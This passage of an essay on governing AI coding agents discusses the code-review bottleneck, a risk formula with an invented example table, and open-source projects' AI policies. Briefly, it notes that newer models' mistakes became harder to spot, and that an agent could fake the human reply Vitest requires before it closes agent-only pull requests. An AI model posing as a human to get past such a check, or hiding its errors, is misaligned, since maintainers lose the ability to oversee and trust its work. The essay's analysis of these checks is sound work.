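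These answers are recollections from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses. In independent research, Chen and Stratton also blamed a review bottleneck when companies wrote more code without completing more issues. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites more dramatic figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. Heavy users may differ from other teams in many ways, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of the increase AI caused.

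Having AI do more of the reviewing hasn't clearly solved the problem. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet people who used it found the review volume slightly harder to manage than people who didn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, but the result doesn't support the idea that AI review removes the overload. Developers found AI review more helpful when their organisation gave review enough time and resources, and when code authors checked their work more thoroughly before submitting it.

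### Would rules about risk and responsibility last longer?

A team could base its rules on how much damage a mistake would do and how easily someone could find it, rather than on a task's length or a list of permitted tasks, and make a named person responsible for every change. In the calendar program, choosing a colour for today's date and writing code to delete old events are both small jobs, but they would need different checks. Anyone can see a wrong colour and change it back, while faulty deletion code may lose users' data before anyone notices. The deletion job needs a backup, a trial on copied data and a developer who has read the code, however long the job takes.

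A simple formula shows which parts of such a rule are likely to last:

expected damage per task = (1 − p) × m × L

Here p is the agent's success rate, m is the share of its failures that checking misses, and L is the loss from a missed failure. The figures below are invented.

| Task and conditions | p | m | L | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of today's date | 80% | 5% | $10 | $0.10 |
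| Deleting old events | 80% | 20% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| The same, with a better model | 95% | 20% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Better model and better checks | 95% | 1% | $50,000 | $25 |
| Better model, but its failures are harder to spot | 95% | 80% | $50,000 | $2,000 |

Losing data does the same harm whichever model the team uses. Even after the model improves a lot, deleting events is still thousands of times as risky as choosing a colour, so the team can keep treating the two differently.

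Some evidence suggests that people find this kind of rule workable. Anthropic's staff already considered stakes and ease of checking, and many open-source projects make the contributor responsible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they didn't consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a pull request. They cared more about whether a person had explained, tested and taken ownership of it.

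The open-source policies have changed often, but mostly for reasons other than new models. Hora and colleagues found 31 revisions with a clear explanation. Most of the explanations concern quality checks, disclosure, human responsibility or making the policy easier to find, and none mentions a more capable model. But most of the policies date from 2026, so few have been in place through many model releases.

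A team whose rule is to delegate work that is easy to check will also tend to benefit from new models without rewriting the rule, because training favours work that a program can check.

The strongest reason to doubt these rules is that how hard mistakes are to find also changes from model to model. The last row of the table shows that a model that fails less often can do as much damage as before if its remaining mistakes are harder to find. METR's maintainers saw a change in that direction between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But better models can also write tests and review code, which makes some mistakes easier to find. A team would have to remeasure m from time to time, for example by planting known faults in a few changes and counting how many its reviewers catch.

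People may also become less able to check agents' work. Some of Anthropic's staff worried about losing the programming skills they needed to supervise Claude, and a few sometimes worked without it to stay in practice. A rule that requires an expert to read risky code will fail if the team stops producing such experts. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of developers said that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

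Loose rules are also hard to enforce. TheLibre.News argues that open-source guidelines on AI are unenforceable because a project can't know for certain who or what wrote the code and has to trust the contributor. Words like "significant" leave room for argument. The game engine Godot tries to be more precise by presuming that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial, but a single wrong line can delete a user's data.

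The person named as responsible for code may not understand it. One interviewee in the review study described authors who merely passed the reviewer's comments to an agent, which left "zero responsibility on the authors". Projects often penalize low-quality AI contributions. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures, of which 48.4% involved closing pull requests with little or no review and 20.8% involved banning or blocking users. It isn't known how many legitimate contributors these measures discourage.

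Some projects instead set conditions that they can enforce without knowing who wrote the code. Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once, which limits the load on reviewers. The testing tool Vitest labels contributions that seem to come from an agent working alone, and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. An agent could write that response too, so a maintainer may still have to ask a question that only someone who understands the change could answer.
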